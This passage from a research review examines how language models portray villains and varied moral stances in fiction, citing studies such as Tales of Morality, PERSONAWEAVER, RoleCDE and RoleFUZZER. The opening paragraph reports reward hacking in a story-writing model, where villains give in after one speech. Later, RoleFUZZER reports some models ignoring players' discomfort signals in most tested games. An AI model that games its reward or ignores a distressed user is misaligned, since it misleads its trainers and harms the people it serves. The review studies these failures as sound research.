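Avoiding assistant training may not be enough if later training for stories also rewards agreeable endings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a story-writing model with a reward model and added penalties for bad habits during training. One penalty was for villains and skeptics who give up their position within one scene, often in tears after a short speech by the hero. Such a villain may be wicked at first but hardly resists the hero.

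### Which values models overuse

A model can have a moral bias even when nobody asks it for a villain. For *Tales of Morality* (2025), Rezapour, Jeoung and colleagues had online workers write about 456 short fictional stories in response to 59 morally charged photographs. GPT-4o wrote the same number from the same pictures and instructions. The researchers used a dictionary of moral words and a measure of similarity in meaning to estimate how much each story drew on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

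The human stories drew on the five values fairly evenly, while GPT-4o's relied heavily on one of them, care. For a picture of people voting, one person wrote about Frank, who rushes to vote for the board of his local lodge and finds three other ballots, probably from the board members themselves. GPT-4o wrote about a widower whose vote expresses his late wife's hopes for unity.

The workers had also completed a questionnaire about their own moral values, and the researchers gave GPT-4o these profiles to write from. Care still dominated the stories, even when the prompt set another value, such as loyalty, to 5 and care to 0. Care is paired with harm, so a high score could reflect suffering as well as kindness. But GPT-4o's stories also had more positive emotion, less negative emotion and more references to helping others, which suggests the high score reflects kindness.

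The study used only one, now old, model, and counting words is a crude way to find a story's morals. Still, the result suggests a problem with Delphi's reranker. Its only clear gain on a moral concern was in care, so using it with a model like GPT-4o might add more of a value that the model already overuses.

### Assigning each character a moral stance

Instead of hoping for variety, a program can assign it. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2026), in *PERSONAWEAVER*, created characters for games and other virtual worlds in four steps:

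1. A language model proposes ten kinds of background detail for a setting, such as occupation and home, with 30 options for each.
2. The program picks one option of each kind at random.
3. It also picks one of eight moral stances and one of eight ways of reacting to questions, such as refusing, joking or turning hostile.
4. The model corrects impossible combinations, such as a child who works as an engineer, but leaves merely unlikely ones alone.

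The stances range from protecting others and questioning authority to cheating, betraying friends and mocking what people hold sacred. Three of the eight are mainly self-serving, so about 37% of characters receive a self-serving stance. Egoists and villains together make up about 30% of the full Moral RolePlay collection, so the mixture is not far from that of published novels.

The researchers generated 1,000 characters with each method on each of three models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.5. They asked every character to agree or disagree with ten everyday norms, such as that people should not steal. The norms came from Social Chemistry, the collection that also supplied most of Delphi's training data. Characters from two earlier methods overwhelmingly agreed with the norms, while the responses of characters with assigned stances were spread across agreement and disagreement.

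When asked for a broad range of moral perspectives, GPT-4o wrote characters who said more about their values, but those values were still mostly compassion, loyalty and duty.

The random mixing only slightly reduced plausibility. One person rated 50 of GPT-4o's characters from each method on a scale from 0 to 5. The characters averaged 4.82 with assigned stances and between 4.98 and 5.00 with the other methods. Some models followed the assigned reactions less reliably than others. GPT-4o clearly followed each type of reaction at least 87% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna clearly deflected questions only 31% of the time when told to.

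If a character who has been told to cheat disagrees that lying is bad, that mostly shows that the model can follow instructions. The test also can't detect a hypocrite, who would agree with all ten norms and then break them. Hypocrisy was one of the traits that models portrayed worst in Moral RolePlay, so a wider spread of opinions may not produce better villains.

*Breaking the Assistant Mold* (2026), an earlier version of the work, attributes the agreeable characters to training that favors likely text and to training as a helpful assistant. Neither version tests these causes separately.

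### Newer models and opposite failures

Few studies have yet tested how models released in 2026 portray villains. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) includes Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but the models answered survey questions as simulated respondents and did not play characters in a story.

*RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models, most of them from 2025, nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which a character's values conflict with conventional morality, as when profit conflicts with the law. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the character's values in 13% of cases, Grok 3 in 22% and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Such choices could help explain why models struggle to play egoists, since a character who keeps doing the right thing is no longer selfish. But GPT-4o wrote the characters' values specifically to oppose morality, so the moral choice may still suit the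 character's role, as when an export official obeys the law.

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can play a menacing opponent in a game and still respond when the player signals discomfort. GPT-5 mini simulated the players in 240 conversations with each model. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of its conversations. Qwen3-32B and Google's Gemma 4 stayed in the role but ignored the player's safety signals in 58% and 62% of their conversations, respectively.

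These rates would be lower with ordinary players, because the program searched for situations where the models fail. Claude's lapses were also concentrated where players stepped outside the game. But the test covers failures that Moral RolePlay leaves out, such as a villain who goes on threatening a frightened player. He may be completely faithful to the character, but a game company would still want him to stop.

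### How far this applies to norm classifiers

None of these experiments used a norm classifier. Safety training mainly teaches a model how to treat the people it talks to, while a norm classifier responds to what characters do. Both can reward agreeable text, so a generator retrained with a norm classifier might portray villains less faithfully, as OLMo did. Any such loss from a reranker would end when the reranker was switched off.

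The two pressures may also weaken different kinds of villain. Claude kept the threats but lost the scheming. A classifier that reads one sentence at a time would probably do the opposite, because it can easily flag Erawan shoving Maeve but would find nothing wrong with Maeve smiling and asking about his home. Delphi reads the story so far and might detect the scheme, but its reranker favors kindness and would probably steer both characters toward being nicer.

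Moral RolePlay would be a convenient way to measure this. Researchers could have one model play all 800 characters twice, generating five candidates for each response. They would choose a candidate at random in the first run and use the norm classifier's top choice in the second. If the second run portrayed egoists and villains less faithfully but paragons just as faithfully, the classifier would be responsible, because both runs would use the same safety-trained model.
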